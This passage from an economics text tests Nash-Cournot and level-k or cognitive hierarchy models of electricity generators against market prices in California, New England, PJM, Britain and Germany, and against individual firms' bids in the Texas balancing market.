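The predictions depend heavily on what level-0 firms are assumed to do. In the market with two profit-seeking firms, suppose level-0 firms produce 5 GW instead of 15. The price is then $50 instead of $70 with two level-1 firms, and $65 instead of $55 with two level-2 firms, so each price moves to the other side of the Nash price. If level-0 firms produced 10 GW, all levels would play the Nash equilibrium. This dependence is a serious weakness if many firms reason at low levels, which they may. Runco (2016), in *What Model Best Describes Initial Choices in a Cournot Duopoly Experiment?*, fitted several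 models to players' first choices. Level-k fitted best, but with 68.5 percent of players at level 0.

For electricity, the usual level 0 may even predict mistakes in the wrong direction. Yi and Wei's unsophisticated private firm produces more than it would at the Nash equilibrium, so its naivety can help society. The smaller Texas firms, however, sold too little because they asked too much for power from their low-cost plants. Yi and Wei's model also could not show the resulting waste, because both of its sellers have the same constant cost and welfare therefore depends only on total output, not on which firm produces it.

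The restriction to two sellers also matters, because with three identical profit-seeking firms, the level-k outputs in the example would alternate forever between 15 GW and zero as reasoning deepens, rather than converge to the Nash equilibrium. Yi and Wei leave out forward contracts and test their results only on numerical examples, not market data.

An analyst adding such data would have to estimate each firm's level, and levels may not carry over from one setting to another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, estimated people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between a person's levels in the two. People's ranking by level in one family also did not predict their ranking in the other. If the same is true of firms, a level estimated in a day-ahead auction might not predict the firm's behaviour in a new capacity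 market, and the model would be much less useful for judging untried rules.

These models also treat each hour as a separate game. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) extend level-k reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and reason about whole strategies, such as cooperating until the other player stops, instead of single moves. Gill and Rosokha asked participants in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments for their strategies and their beliefs about others' strategies, and classified a substantial fraction as level 1 or level 2. People with greater cognitive ability or more experience tended to reason at higher levels. Electricity firms have plenty of experience, so a similar model could represent both their limited reasoning and their opportunities for tacit collusion. An analyst would still need evidence of the firms' beliefs, which firms do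 not submit with their offers.

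## Evidence from market prices

Economists can't observe what a generating firm believes about its rivals, but hourly prices are public, and they can estimate what most power plants cost to run. Several studies have used these prices and cost estimates to test the Nash-Cournot model. For each hour of some past period, they calculate the price that would have cleared the market if every firm had been a price taker and the price at the Cournot equilibrium, then compare the actual price with both.

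To calculate the competitive price, an analyst ranks the plants by marginal cost and finds the last one needed to meet demand. Calculating the Cournot price also requires the large firms' contract positions and an estimate of how much small producers and importers would sell at a higher price. The predicted price therefore combines any errors in these inputs with any error from assuming full rationality.

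A price well above the competitive level suggests that some firms knew they could raise it. Nash equilibrium requires much more than that, so the comparison with the Cournot price matters more here.

### Three American markets in the summer of 1999

Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2008), in *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, ran this test on California, New England and PJM, the market covering much of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and neighbouring areas. They covered all 2,928 hours from June to September 1999, including 880 peak hours (11 am to 8 pm on weekdays).

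The three markets differed in how much power the producers had already committed to sell. PJM's large producers were still the local utilities and served most customers at retail rates set in advance. The largest, Public Service Electric, could generate 10,270 MW, and its customers used up to 8,947 MW. Such a retail obligation works like a contract position. Bushnell and colleagues put these commitments at 85 percent in PJM, 50 percent in New England and zero in California, where the utilities had sold most of their fuel-burning plants to companies with no retail customers.

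PJM looked the least competitive on every other count. Its ownership was concentrated, and outside supply barely responded to price. According to the estimates, a 10 percent price rise drew about 510 MWh an hour of extra supply from importers and small producers in California, 130 in New England and 80 in PJM, where the estimate covers imports alone.

The table gives the mean price in dollars per MWh, followed by the median.

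| Market and hours | Actual | Competitive | Cournot with obligations | Cournot without obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, peak | 43 / 35 | 35 / 31 | 45 / 40 | same |
| New England, peak | 55 / 33 | 42 / 35 | 55 / 40 | 280 / 146 |
| PJM, peak | 97 / 33 | 35 / 33 | 87 / 36 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| California, off-peak | 24 / 25 | 26 / 27 | 30 / 31 | same |
| New England, off-peak | 29 / 27 | 32 / 31 | 33 / 31 | 86 / 56 |
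| PJM, off-peak | 24 / 18 | 25 / 24 | 33 / 30 | 901 / 1,000 |

Without retail obligations, the Cournot model predicts that PJM's price would reach the $1,000 cap in every peak hour. With the obligations included, the same model of fully rational firms predicts $87, compared with an actual average of $97. Leaving out the obligations added more than $900 to the predicted price, while the model's other errors, including any from assuming full rationality, came to a net $10. An analyst who left out the obligations might have concluded instead that PJM's firms were price takers or did not understand their own market power.

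This result deserves more weight than most good fits because Bushnell and colleagues took the obligations from public records and did not adjust them to match prices. They used actual prices only to position the large firms' residual demand curve, which they drew through the actual price and output in each hour. This pulls the simulated prices somewhat towards the actual ones, but it does not obviously favour either the competitive or the Cournot prices, because they used the same curve for both.

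Their measure of fit equals 1 for a perfect prediction. The Cournot prices score 0.94 in California, 0.82 in New England and 0.78 in PJM, against 0.92, 0.69 and 0.18 for the competitive prices. The measure compares the squared errors with the squared prices, whereas the usual R² compares them with the variation of prices around their average. Guessing the average price in every hour would therefore score about 0.71 in California, 0.30 in New England and 0.12 in PJM. The scores hardly separate the two models in California, and in PJM the competitive model does little better than guessing the average.

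Bushnell and colleagues also regressed actual prices on the simulated Cournot and competitive prices. If the Cournot model were right, its price would have a coefficient of 1 and the competitive price a coefficient of 0. For California's peak hours, the coefficients were 0.89 and 0.13. For peak hours in all three markets, they rejected the competitive model but not the Cournot model. In New England, the Cournot coefficient was 1.69 with a standard error of 0.44, so they failed to reject the Cournot model there partly because the estimate was imprecise. For California's off-peak hours, they rejected both models.

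The medians support the Cournot model less strongly than the means do. The median price in PJM's peak hours was $33, about the same as the competitive model's median. The mean reached $97 only because prices rose as high as $999 in a minority of hours, and the Cournot model does well because it predicts those spikes. This is unsurprising, since the two models predict nearly the same prices when demand is low, but it means that the evidence for Nash behaviour in PJM comes from far fewer than 2,928 observations.

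New England offers a more distinctive test. Its largest producer, Northeast Utilities, could generate 6,947 MW, but its customers used up to 7,440 MW. A firm that must buy power to serve its customers wants a low price, and may run plants at a loss to push the price down. The median Cournot price in September's off-peak hours was therefore $27.21, below the competitive median of $31.02. The actual median was $25.55. This low price may reflect sophisticated strategy, but average off-peak prices were also below the competitive estimate in California and PJM, where firms in the model have no such motive. Owners there may have kept plants running overnight to avoid the cost of restarting them, and New England's owners could have done the same.

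The Cournot model also fit prices better than it fit individual firms' output. Bushnell and colleagues concluded from production data that firms outside California used more complex strategies than Cournot.

The test takes the firms' obligations as given, but these were not equilibrium choices. In a related model, Bushnell calculated that Californian firms would commit 55 percent in equilibrium, but they had committed nothing. In the 1999 simulations, each of the five large Californian firms could have raised its profit by 4 to 6 percent by committing 1 percent of its capacity. State regulators had put up barriers to the utilities signing long-term contracts, which could explain the lack of commitments without assuming that the firms overlooked this profit. The large PJM firms had inherited their obligations from regulation and would have earned more with smaller ones.

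### California before and during its crisis

California's low commitments became expensive in 2000. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, compared prices from June 1998 to October 2000 with the competitive level. To allow for breakdowns, they drew 100 random sets of plant outages for each hour and averaged the resulting marginal costs. They attributed $5.55 billion of spending, with a standard error of $1.19 billion, to prices above the competitive level. That was 33 percent of what buyers paid, excluding power from nuclear and other plants that ran under separate arrangements.

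The excess rose and fell with demand. It averaged less than 2 percent from December to April in both winters, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In June 2000 the average price was $120 per MWh, against a competitive estimate of $54. Spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Borenstein and colleagues attributed 59 percent of the increase to market power, 21 percent to higher production costs and 20 percent to the higher profits that low-cost plants would have earned even under perfect competition.

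These figures are strong evidence against price taking. But Borenstein and colleagues did not calculate Cournot prices, so the excess could be smaller or larger than Nash equilibrium predicts. They also caution that the excess includes the effects of bad judgment and confusion among generators.

Another objection to comparing price with marginal cost, made in the Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power*, is that plants needed only at peak times must sometimes earn more than their running costs, or nobody would build them. In a competitive market, though, they earn this only when capacity is full. Puller, in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* (2007), studied the hour from 5 to 6 pm each day from April 1998 to November 2000 and found that the five large firms nearly always had unused capacity in plants that were already running. The price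 exceeded the cost of using that capacity by an average of about $20 to $61 per MWh, depending on the firm and location, so a price taker would have sold the extra power.

Puller also simulated the Cournot price and the price that a cartel of the five firms would have charged. Actual prices averaged $16.22 above the competitive level, $3.28 above the Cournot level and $52.03 below the cartel level. Only the gap from the Cournot price was statistically insignificant, but the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly below the Cournot level to about $8 above it. From June to August 2000, prices averaged $43 above the Cournot level, a statistically significant difference.

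To separate firms' behaviour from changes in demand, Puller estimated how large a margin firms took relative to the Cournot margin. For a firm with spare capacity, this adds one factor, θ, to the Cournot markup formula given earlier:

(p − cᵢ)/p = θᵢ sᵢ/ε,

where sᵢ is now the firm's share of the large firms' output, and ε is the elasticity of the demand that they face together. A price taker has a θ of zero and a Cournot firm has a θ of 1. In a cartel of five equal firms, each would have a θ of 5.

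| Period | Elasticity of demand facing large firms | Average margin per MWh | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1998 to mid-April 1999 | 2.38 | $10.88 | 0.97 |
| Mid-April 1999 to November 2000 | 0.97 | $26.96 | 0.97 |
| June to November 2000 | 0.69 | $74.05 | 1.54 |

The average margin more than doubled from the first period to the second, although θ stayed the same. Margins rose because the firms' customers had fewer alternatives, not because the firms had become more aggressive or more skilled. In the last period, which is part of the second and includes the worst of the crisis, θ is significantly above the Cournot value.

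A market-wide θ near 1 could result from a mix of two colluding firms and three price takers, so Puller also estimated θ for each firm. From April 1999, the estimates ranged from 0.81 for Duke to 1.21 for Southern, except for Dynegy's, which was 1.75 but lacked data on some of its plants. These figures make a mixture of cartel members and price takers unlikely for most of the period, although Puller could not rule out some tacit collusion by Southern and Dynegy in 2000.

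This is probably the best market-price evidence for Nash-Cournot behaviour, but the close match poses a slight problem for the theory. Californian firms submitted supply schedules, and some may have had forward contracts that Puller could not observe. Both are reasons for a rational firm to accept less than the Cournot margin, and Puller notes that omitting them biases θ downwards. Firms that took Cournot-sized margins may therefore have been withholding more than was individually profitable. For 2000, Puller lists several explanations that are indistinguishable in the data, including changing beliefs about rivals and "some average of various nonequilibrium behavior".

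### Britain: prices too low, then too high

*Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market* (Wolfram, 1999) found that prices in England and Wales were above marginal cost but far below what most oligopoly models predict. Two companies, National Power and PowerGen, dominated generation, and consumers hardly responded to the price. Under these conditions, the Cournot model predicts high prices. Possible reasons why prices were lower include regulation, the threat of new competitors and financial contracts.

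Contracts explain less in England and Wales than in PJM. Sweeting (2004) reports in *Market Power in the England and Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000* that Wolfram, studying 1992 to 1994, found that market power changed less than expected when contract cover changed a great deal, but did respond to the regulator's actions. Profit-seeking firms might well hold prices down to keep a regulator from intervening. A model of a single hour leaves out that motive, so it would predict too high a price even if it described the firms' reasoning perfectly.

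Crawford (2007) studied bidding in the same market with a different equilibrium model, in which the firm that sets the price has different incentives from its rivals. When the model allows for the potential costs of exploiting capacity limits, it predicts markups of 22 to 23 percent in bids at peak demand, very close to Wolfram's estimates. So the earlier models may have failed to match those estimates because they described the wrong game, not because the firms failed to play an equilibrium.

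Sweeting's data cover January 1995 to September 2000, when National Power and PowerGen sold or closed many plants and their combined share of capacity fell from almost 65 percent to less than 30 percent. In a Cournot model, this should have brought prices closer to cost. Instead, the average margin rose from 4 percent of the price in 1995/96 to 33 percent in 1998/99.

To find out why, Sweeting estimated what each company would have earned from alternative bids. In 1995 and 1996 their actual bids were roughly best responses, provided that contracts covered most of their output, as the evidence suggests. From late 1996, either company could have earned more at the time by lowering its bids and selling more power. The companies may have failed to find a best response, but Sweeting shows that their bids were also consistent with tacit collusion. Or they may have accepted lower spot market profits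 to get better terms on their next contracts. Under either of the last two explanations, they were giving up money in one hour to earn more later.

The regulator's influence could also make rational firms look incompetent to an analyst who didn't know about it. In April 1994 the two companies promised to keep average prices below a cap for two years. They met the target for the financial year by selling at very low prices in February and March 1995, when the average margin over marginal cost was negative.

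### Germany: two models with the same fit

In all these markets, the result depends on what the analyst knows about contracts. Willems and colleagues show how wrong the result can be when the contracts are unknown. They modelled the German market in January and February 2006, when two firms owned about half of the generating capacity and two others had about 15 percent each. They used a Cournot model and a supply function model with the same costs and demand. The firms' contract positions were not public, so the researchers tried a range of values and looked for the best match to prices on the German power exchange.

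The measure of fit is similar to R², so a negative value means the model predicts prices less accurately than always guessing the average. In the versions below, small producers always run at full capacity.

| Model | Contract assumption | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Price-taking firms | Makes no difference | −0.21 |
| Cournot | No contracts | −1.50 |
| Cournot | 30% of capacity, plus 22% of remaining sales | 0.825 |
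| Supply functions, best-fitting equilibrium | No contracts | 0.836 |
| Supply functions, best-fitting equilibrium | 30% of capacity | 0.665 |

The best versions of the two models explain almost exactly the same share of the price variation, but they describe firms' behaviour in incompatible ways. In one, firms have sold much of their power forward and ignore their rivals' response to a higher price, while in the other they have sold nothing forward and take that response into account. Both models assume that firms optimise perfectly and differ only in their other assumptions.

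Willems and colleagues also had some freedom in fitting the supply function model, because it has many equilibria and they could pick the one that fitted best. Even so, its fit varied much less than the Cournot model's. In the version published in 2009, they recommend the supply function model for long-term questions such as mergers, and prefer Cournot for short-term analysis because it can include more detail about the network.

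The German prices might have distinguished between the models if reliable contract data had been available. When the models included no contracts, no version of the Cournot model did better than the constant guess, while the supply function model did well. The PJM test was much more informative because retail obligations there were documented.

### Why a matching price is weak evidence of rationality

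In the two-firm market used earlier, forward sales of 6 GW each brought the price down to $52. The price would also be $52 if the firms had no contracts but each overproduced by 2 GW, through overconfidence or bad arithmetic, or if they held the price down because they feared a price cap. If the analyst may also choose how strongly consumers respond to price, there is no obvious limit to the number of explanations that fit.

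Even if the analyst knows the costs, contracts and demand exactly, errors can cancel, as they did in one case with a public planner. If the two firms have no contracts and produce 12 GW and 8 GW, the price is still the Nash price of $60, so the analyst can't tell from it that neither firm has chosen its best response.

For the same reason, these studies provide little evidence about models of limited reasoning. They compare Cournot firms with price takers, and sometimes with a cartel. In the two-firm market, the average price under the cognitive hierarchy model was only about $1 below the Nash price. A test that cannot exclude an average error of several dollars cannot distinguish between the two models. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting average prices, but it matters a good deal for predicting which plants will run or how much each firm will earn.

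Evidence from prices is weaker when cost data are poor. Economists who lack good cost data often infer firms' margins from how prices move as demand changes. Kim and Knittel tested this method in California by estimating margins without using the available cost data, then comparing the estimates with margins calculated from those data. The estimates were poor. One known weakness of the method is that it measures how margins change with demand, not how large they are. Colluding firms, for example, may have to reduce their margins when demand is high, because that is when each has most to gain by undercutting the others. Economists using the method could then mistake a cartel for a competitive market. Wolfram's estimates of this kind for Britain were too imprecise to reject either perfect competition or the markups calculated from costs.

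The prices in these tests date from 1992 to 2006, before large batteries were common. A firm with a battery chooses when to sell as well as how much, so a model that treats each hour separately may fit a modern market less well, even if the firms are rational. To find out whether a particular firm is making mistakes, an analyst needs the firm's bids, costs and contract position, and has to work out what the firm could have earned by bidding differently.

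## Evidence from individual firms' bids in Texas

Economists who study competition usually see prices but not costs. They assume that firms choose best responses and work backwards to the costs that would explain the prices. They can't then test the assumption, because almost any offer is a best response for some set of costs. In the early Texas electricity market, researchers had each firm's offers and could calculate its costs without using those offers.

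Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used this to compare firms' actual offers with the offers that would have earned them the most. They estimated each plant's costs much as Borenstein and Bushnell did for California, but used actual daily gas prices and monthly coal prices instead of forecasts, and added the price of pollution permits. Texas has few connections to neighbouring grids, so they did not have to guess at imports. Almost no consumers faced the wholesale price, so demand in each auction was fixed, and subtracting the rivals' offers from it gives a firm's residual demand directly.

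Hortaçsu and Puller studied the balancing auction described earlier. When demand was higher than the day-ahead schedules, the grid operator bought extra power. When it was lower, the operator sold power back to firms, which cut their output and saved the fuel. They used data from 6:00 to 6:15 pm, when plants that could change output quickly were likely to be running, on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003. They left out hours with congestion between zones, about a quarter of the total.

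### The best-response offer

Let Dᵢ(p) be firm i's residual demand at price p and Cᵢ its total cost, and suppose it has sold Fᵢ MWh under contract at a fixed price fᵢ. Its hourly profit is

πᵢ(p) = p Dᵢ(p) − Cᵢ(Dᵢ(p)) − (p − fᵢ)Fᵢ.

The last term is there because the firm receives fᵢ instead of p on the contracted power. If the price rises by a dollar, the firm earns a dollar more on each of the Dᵢ(p) − Fᵢ MWh that it has not sold in advance. It also loses Rᵢ MWh of sales, where Rᵢ is the slope of residual demand, and each of those MWh was earning p − cᵢ. At the best price the gain equals the loss, so

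p − cᵢ = (qᵢ − Fᵢ)/Rᵢ.

This is the formula given earlier for a firm that bids a supply function. In the balancing auction, qᵢ is the change from the firm's schedule, and Fᵢ is the part of its contracts that the schedule doesn't cover.

A firm has to submit its offer before it knows demand or its rivals' contract positions. Hortaçsu and Puller show that this uncertainty does not reduce the firm's profit if surprises move residual demand left or right without changing its slope. The best combinations of price and quantity for each level of demand then lie on one rising curve, which the firm can submit as its offer. It would not want to change that offer even after seeing everyone else's. The condition holds if a rival with a larger contract position offers a fixed amount more at every price. This was roughly true in the data, where a typical change in a firm's contract position altered the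 slope of its offer by about 4 percent of the average slope.

Suppose a firm has no contracts and a marginal cost of $30 per MWh. It could sell 800 MWh at a price of $30, and it loses 40 MWh of sales for each dollar above that. Its best response is to offer 40 MWh for each dollar by which the price exceeds $30. The price settles at $40, and the firm sells 400 MWh and earns $4,000. If it wrongly believes it would lose only 10 MWh per dollar, it offers 10 MWh for each dollar above cost. The price is then $46, but the firm sells only 160 MWh and earns $2,560. Its offer is too steep, meaning that its asking price rises too fast with quantity, and most of the benefit of the higher price goes to its rivals.

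The formula also gives a way to estimate the firms' secret contract positions. A firm that produces more than its contract position should offer above marginal cost, and one that produces less, and so must buy the difference, should offer below it. The firm's offer curve therefore crosses its marginal cost curve at the contract position, and Hortaçsu and Puller used the crossing point as their estimate. The method works even if a firm gets the size of the markup wrong, as long as it knows when to offer above cost and when to offer below, which every firm they interviewed understood.

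### What firms earned and what they could have earned

Hortaçsu and Puller scored each firm on a scale where zero means staying out of the auction and 100 percent means best-response bidding. The table lists eight of the 35 firms. Sales include reductions in output, counted as positive numbers.

| Firm | Possible gain per hour | Actual gain per hour | Share achieved | Best-response sales (MW) | Actual sales (MW) |
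|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% | 507 | 431 |
| TXU | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% | 441 | 133 |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | $185 | 8% | 352 | 35 |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | $140 | 6% | 396 | 12 |
| Calpine | $2,214 | $820 | 37% | 408 | 102 |
| City of Bryan | $488 | $221 | 45% | 56 | 30 |
| Brownsville | $343 | $173 | 50% | 42 | 17 |
| Denton | $31 | $11 | 35% | 3 | 1 |

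Reliant, the firm with the most at stake in the auction, was the only one to earn clearly more than half of its possible gain. Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that firms with large stakes bid close to the theoretical benchmark, but this describes Reliant much better than TXU, which owned more capacity and earned 39 percent of its possible gain. Firms with larger stakes did tend to bid better. Among firms that submitted their own offers, each extra 100 MW of best-response sales was associated with earning about 9 more percentage points of the possible gain. Across all firms, though, size alone explained only 15 percent of the variation. Central Power and Light and Guadalupe had about as much to gain as Calpine but gained almost nothing.

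In nearly all the mistakes, firms asked too much to sell extra power or offered too little to buy it back. On one evening in May 2002, Guadalupe had a plant that could raise or lower its output at a cost of about $28 per MWh. It offered no extra power until the price reached $33, and it would not buy power back to save its own fuel until the price fell to $11. Smaller firms typically bid this way, pricing themselves out of the auction as both sellers and buyers. Two infrequent bidders even did worse than they would have by staying out.

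Hortaçsu and colleagues later scaled the hourly figures for 12 of these firms up to a year and estimated that bidding well, rather than staying out, would gain each firm $4.3 million to $37.4 million. These amounts are total possible gains, not losses from bidding badly, and Reliant, at the top of the range, was already earning most of its possible gain. The same calculation implies that Bryan was giving up about $2.3 million a year and Guadalupe about $19 million. These figures are probably too large because they treat every hour like the early evening, when demand is high.

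### Explanations other than bad bidding

To test whether firms could have done better without hindsight, Hortaçsu and Puller tried a crude rule that any firm could have followed at the time. The grid operator published the combined offers of all firms two days after each auction. A firm could subtract its own offers from the total, assume that its rivals would repeat what they had offered three days earlier, and calculate its best response. Hortaçsu and colleagues report that the rule would have raised TXU's share of its possible profit from 39 to 97 percent and Guadalupe's from 6 to 99 percent. It would have significantly outperformed the actual offers of every firm but Reliant.

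The format of the offers can't explain the losses either, because the rule met the auction's requirements. The auction allowed 40 price steps, but Reliant used only about 22, and no other firm averaged more than 13. Even so, TXU's actual profit was only 60 percent of what it could have earned with 12 evenly spaced steps.

Unmeasured costs are harder to rule out. The cost estimates include only plants already running, so start-up costs do not arise, and larger firms' plants could not change output any faster than smaller firms' plants. Industry officials told the researchers that changing output at short notice had no meaningful cost. Hortaçsu and colleagues also describe a medium-sized firm that needed about 500 MW to cover its contracts. A firm with an unmeasured cost of raising output should ask more than its best-response price for the first extra megawatts. This firm asked about $35,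 which was below both its best response of about $40 and its marginal cost of $43. However, this is one offer from one firm, and it is not evidence about the cost of reducing output.

The evidence against several other explanations is clearer. Risk aversion does not explain the steep offers, because the best-response curve earns the most at every level of demand, so a risk-averse firm would choose it too. Collusion would require Reliant and TXU to pay many small firms to sell nothing. The firms probably did not overstate their capacity, since each of the 12 at some point ran at about three quarters or more of the capacity it declared. Public ownership does not explain the steep offers either, since publicly owned utilities did not bid noticeably worse than investor-owned ones.

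That leaves the possibility that bidding well wasn't worth the expense. One market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year, or $114 an hour, to run. Denton had only $31 an hour at stake, so it was right not to make that investment. Since the auction handled so little of the power, firms may also have put their effort into contracts. If they handled their contracts perfectly, they could have earned as much as 80 percent of their possible overall profit, on average.

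For Guadalupe this argument looks weak. By the figures above, a trading desk would have paid for itself within a few months, and the firm could instead have hired another company to bid for it. One can still call its behaviour rational by treating the managers' attention as limited and assuming that they did not know how much money was at stake. Either way, an analyst who predicts the firm's offers from a best response will be badly wrong, and the reason it did not play its best response matters for forecasting only if that reason might soon go away.

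### The cost of steep offers

Hortaçsu and Puller also estimated how much it cost to run expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle. Meeting balancing demand cost an average of $29,874 an hour. It would have cost $23,571 if every firm had offered power at marginal cost, so the waste was $6,303 an hour, or 27 percent of that minimum.

To find out which firms caused the waste, they recalculated the cost with the six best bidders, including Reliant, TXU and Calpine, offering at marginal cost and the other firms' offers unchanged. The cost fell by only $1,203. They attribute the remaining $5,100, or 81 percent of the waste, to the other firms' steep offers.

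The split is rough. Incomplete data limited the calculation to 62 of 220 auctions, mostly from the market's first six months. Some of the $5,100 is ordinary market power, because even a small firm's best response was a few dollars above cost. Part of the $1,203 is error, because TXU and Calpine were also far from best responding. The conclusion that small firms' bidding caused more waste than large firms' market power would hold even if these numbers changed by a fairly big amount.

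Regulators do not usually look for waste of this kind. The Texas market monitor had a rule known as "small fish swim free", which reflected the usual view that only large firms can do much harm.

### Twelve firms in a cognitive hierarchy

The 2008 study showed that firms departed from best responses, but it had no theory of what they would do instead. Hortaçsu and colleagues supplied one by fitting a cognitive hierarchy model, in which each firm best responds to rivals it believes reason less deeply than it does. They modelled 12 firms with 66 percent of the state's capacity in 99 auctions from August 2002 to January 2003, and took the other firms' offers as given.

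Their level-0 firm supplies its contract position whatever the price, whereas level-0 players in most laboratory applications choose at random. Its offer is therefore a vertical line on a graph with price on the vertical axis. A level-1 firm believes that all 11 of its modelled rivals do this, so it expects only the firms outside the model to sell more when the price rises. In the earlier example, suppose that 10 of the 40 MWh that the firm loses per dollar go to outside firms and 30 go to modelled rivals. A level-1 firm expects to lose only the 10, so it submits the same steep offer that earned $2,560. A level-2 firm expects some of its rivals to be level 1, so it also counts part of the 30 and submits a flatter offer.

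Offers get flatter with each level of reasoning, whereas output in the earlier Cournot examples swings back and forth. This is because a firm that expects its rivals to respond more strongly to price should respond more strongly itself. The offers converge quickly, and in the published examples the level 4 and level 5 offers are almost the same.

Nobody can observe a firm's level, so Hortaçsu and colleagues linked it to size. The probabilities of firm i's possible levels follow a Poisson distribution whose parameter is

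τᵢ = exp(γ₀ + γ₁ × sizeᵢ),

where size is the amount the firm would sell on average if it best responded. Rivals know a firm's size but not its level. For each of 21 levels, the researchers calculated what every firm would have offered in every auction, and then chose γ₀ and γ₁ to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual offers near the market price. The smallest of the 12 firms had about a 50 percent chance of being level 0, 35 percent of being level 1 and 10 percent of being level 2. Only the largest firms were likely to be at levels where offers come close to a best response.

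The effect of size may partly reflect expertise. Hortaçsu and colleagues used LinkedIn and other public sources to look up the people who probably ran each firm's trading. When they added an indicator for a degree in economics, business or finance, the estimated effect of size fell from 14.6 to 3.1. This result is only suggestive, because it rests on 12 firms and some guesswork about who did the bidding, but it agrees with what the researchers saw on visits in 2004. Larger firms had trading floors, custom software and several employees with doctorates. Staff at smaller firms mostly knew about running the plant, had little time for the auction, and did not seem to think in terms of residual demand. In their slides, they describe a trader at a small municipal utility who had spent most of a long career in system operations.

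They considered quantal response equilibrium and rejected it, because the small Texas firms chose unprofitable offers again and again, not just occasionally.

### How well the model predicts profits

Hortaçsu and colleagues tested the model by regressing firms' actual profits on the profits it predicted. They did the same for a second model, in which each firm best responds to its rivals' actual offers. Every firm does this in a Nash equilibrium, so the second model's failure also counts against Nash equilibrium. R² is the share of the variation in actual profits that a model explains. The slope would be 1 if actual profit rose by a dollar with each extra dollar of predicted profit.

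| | Cognitive hierarchy | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| All auctions, R² | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| All auctions, slope | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Nuclear outage, R² | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Nuclear outage, slope | 0.70 | 0.26 |

In a regression covering all the auctions, adding the best-response prediction to the cognitive hierarchy's prediction raised R² only from 0.67 to 0.69.

The lower half of the table reports a test of the model on data that were not used to estimate it. From 2 October to 27 November 2002, a nuclear plant's output was about 2,300 MW below normal. Hortaçsu and colleagues re-estimated the model without those weeks and used it to predict profits during them.

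This is a better test than fitting the same data twice, but it is easier than it sounds because firms that had submitted steep offers in September kept doing so in October. A forecast that each firm would bid as before might have done as well as the cognitive hierarchy, but the study does not include that comparison. The best-response model also has no parameters to fit, whereas the cognitive hierarchy's γ₀ and γ₁ carry information from past offers about which firms bid badly. The result shows that bidding errors were persistent and related to firm size, and that an analyst who knows this can forecast profits much better than one who assumes best responses. It is weaker evidence that firms hold the beliefs the model attributes to them.

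The outage also allows a test that does not depend on the model. The loss of nuclear output left the remaining plants with less cheap capacity to spare, so each firm could expect its rivals to respond less to price. A firm that thinks about its rivals should then have made its own offers steeper, adding less output for each extra dollar. The three largest firms added about 73 MW per dollar before the outage and 48 MW less than that during it. The three smallest firms added 1.32 MW per dollar before the outage and 1.30 MW during it.

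The small firms had little to cut, but a cut in the same proportion as the large firms' would still have been detectable. It would have lowered their figure by about 0.86 MW per dollar, and the standard error is only 0.18. The small firms did adjust their offers when their own costs changed, so they apparently paid attention to their plants but not to their competitors, as one would expect of firms at the bottom of the hierarchy. The large firms' response shrinks from 48 to 19 MW per dollar after allowing for changes in their own costs and for fixed differences between firms, but it remains clear.

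### Better bidding and mergers

Hortaçsu and colleagues also used their fitted model of how firms bid to simulate what would happen if smaller firms had the estimated sophistication of larger ones. The table gives the change in the cost of producing balancing power. It also includes the mergers mentioned earlier, in which the larger firm's traders take over the bidding for both firms.

| Change | When the operator buys extra power | When the operator sells power back |
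|---|---|---|
| Six smallest firms bid like the median firm | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| Three smallest firms bid like the median firm | −4.7% | −14.2% |
| Firms above the median bid like the largest | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Smallest and largest firms merge | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest firms merge | +10.3% | +10.4% |
| Two largest firms merge | +18.4% | +48.7% |

Most of the saving from better bidding comes directly from the improved firms' own offers. If their rivals didn't notice the improvement and left their offers unchanged, the savings in the first row would still be 6.2 and 17.6 percent.

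A Nash model would not capture the benefit of merging the smallest firm with the largest, because it assumes that both already bid optimally, so better traders could not improve the bids. In such a model, the merger changes only the incentive to raise the price, since the merged firm gains from a higher price at both sets of plants. The model can therefore show only harm or, at best, no effect.

Suppose, however, that a small firm's offers are so steep that its 400 MW plant, which costs $30 per MWh to run, stands idle while the operator runs one that costs $40. That wastes $4,000 an hour. If the firm merged with one that had skilled traders, they would run the cheaper plant because it is profitable. The merged firm would have slightly more market power, but in the simulation the resulting loss is smaller than the savings from better bidding. Merging with a medium-sized firm would save less,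 because that firm already offers more of its capacity, and would increase market power more.

This is a weak argument for allowing mergers. A small firm could get the same expertise by hiring a consultant or contracting out its bidding, without increasing concentration. Hortaçsu and colleagues suggest that the grid operator might hand out material explaining how much money firms forgo by making vertical offers. The mergers they model also change only the bidding in the balancing auction, whereas a real merger would also affect contracts and day-ahead schedules, which cover nearly all the power. The percentages apply only to the cost of balancing power, so they would be much smaller as a share of the cost of all electricity in Texas.

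### How much depends on level 0 and on inferred contracts

Hortaçsu and colleagues chose their level-0 rule after seeing that the firms earning the lowest share of their possible profits submitted nearly vertical offers. A critic could call this circular, because the rule was based on the same bidders whose behavior it is then found to fit. They reply that the obvious alternatives fail. If level-0 firms offered at marginal cost, higher-level firms' offers would start out flatter than the best response and steepen toward it, so no firm at any level would offer too steeply. But all 12 firms sold less on average than they would have with their best response.

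The reply is convincing about marginal-cost bidding, but the predictions still depend heavily on the level-0 rule, as they did in the earlier Cournot examples. In a new market, an analyst would not know which rule to use until the firms had been bidding for a while. The model is therefore more useful for describing Texas and simulating changes there than for predicting what will happen in a market that has not opened.

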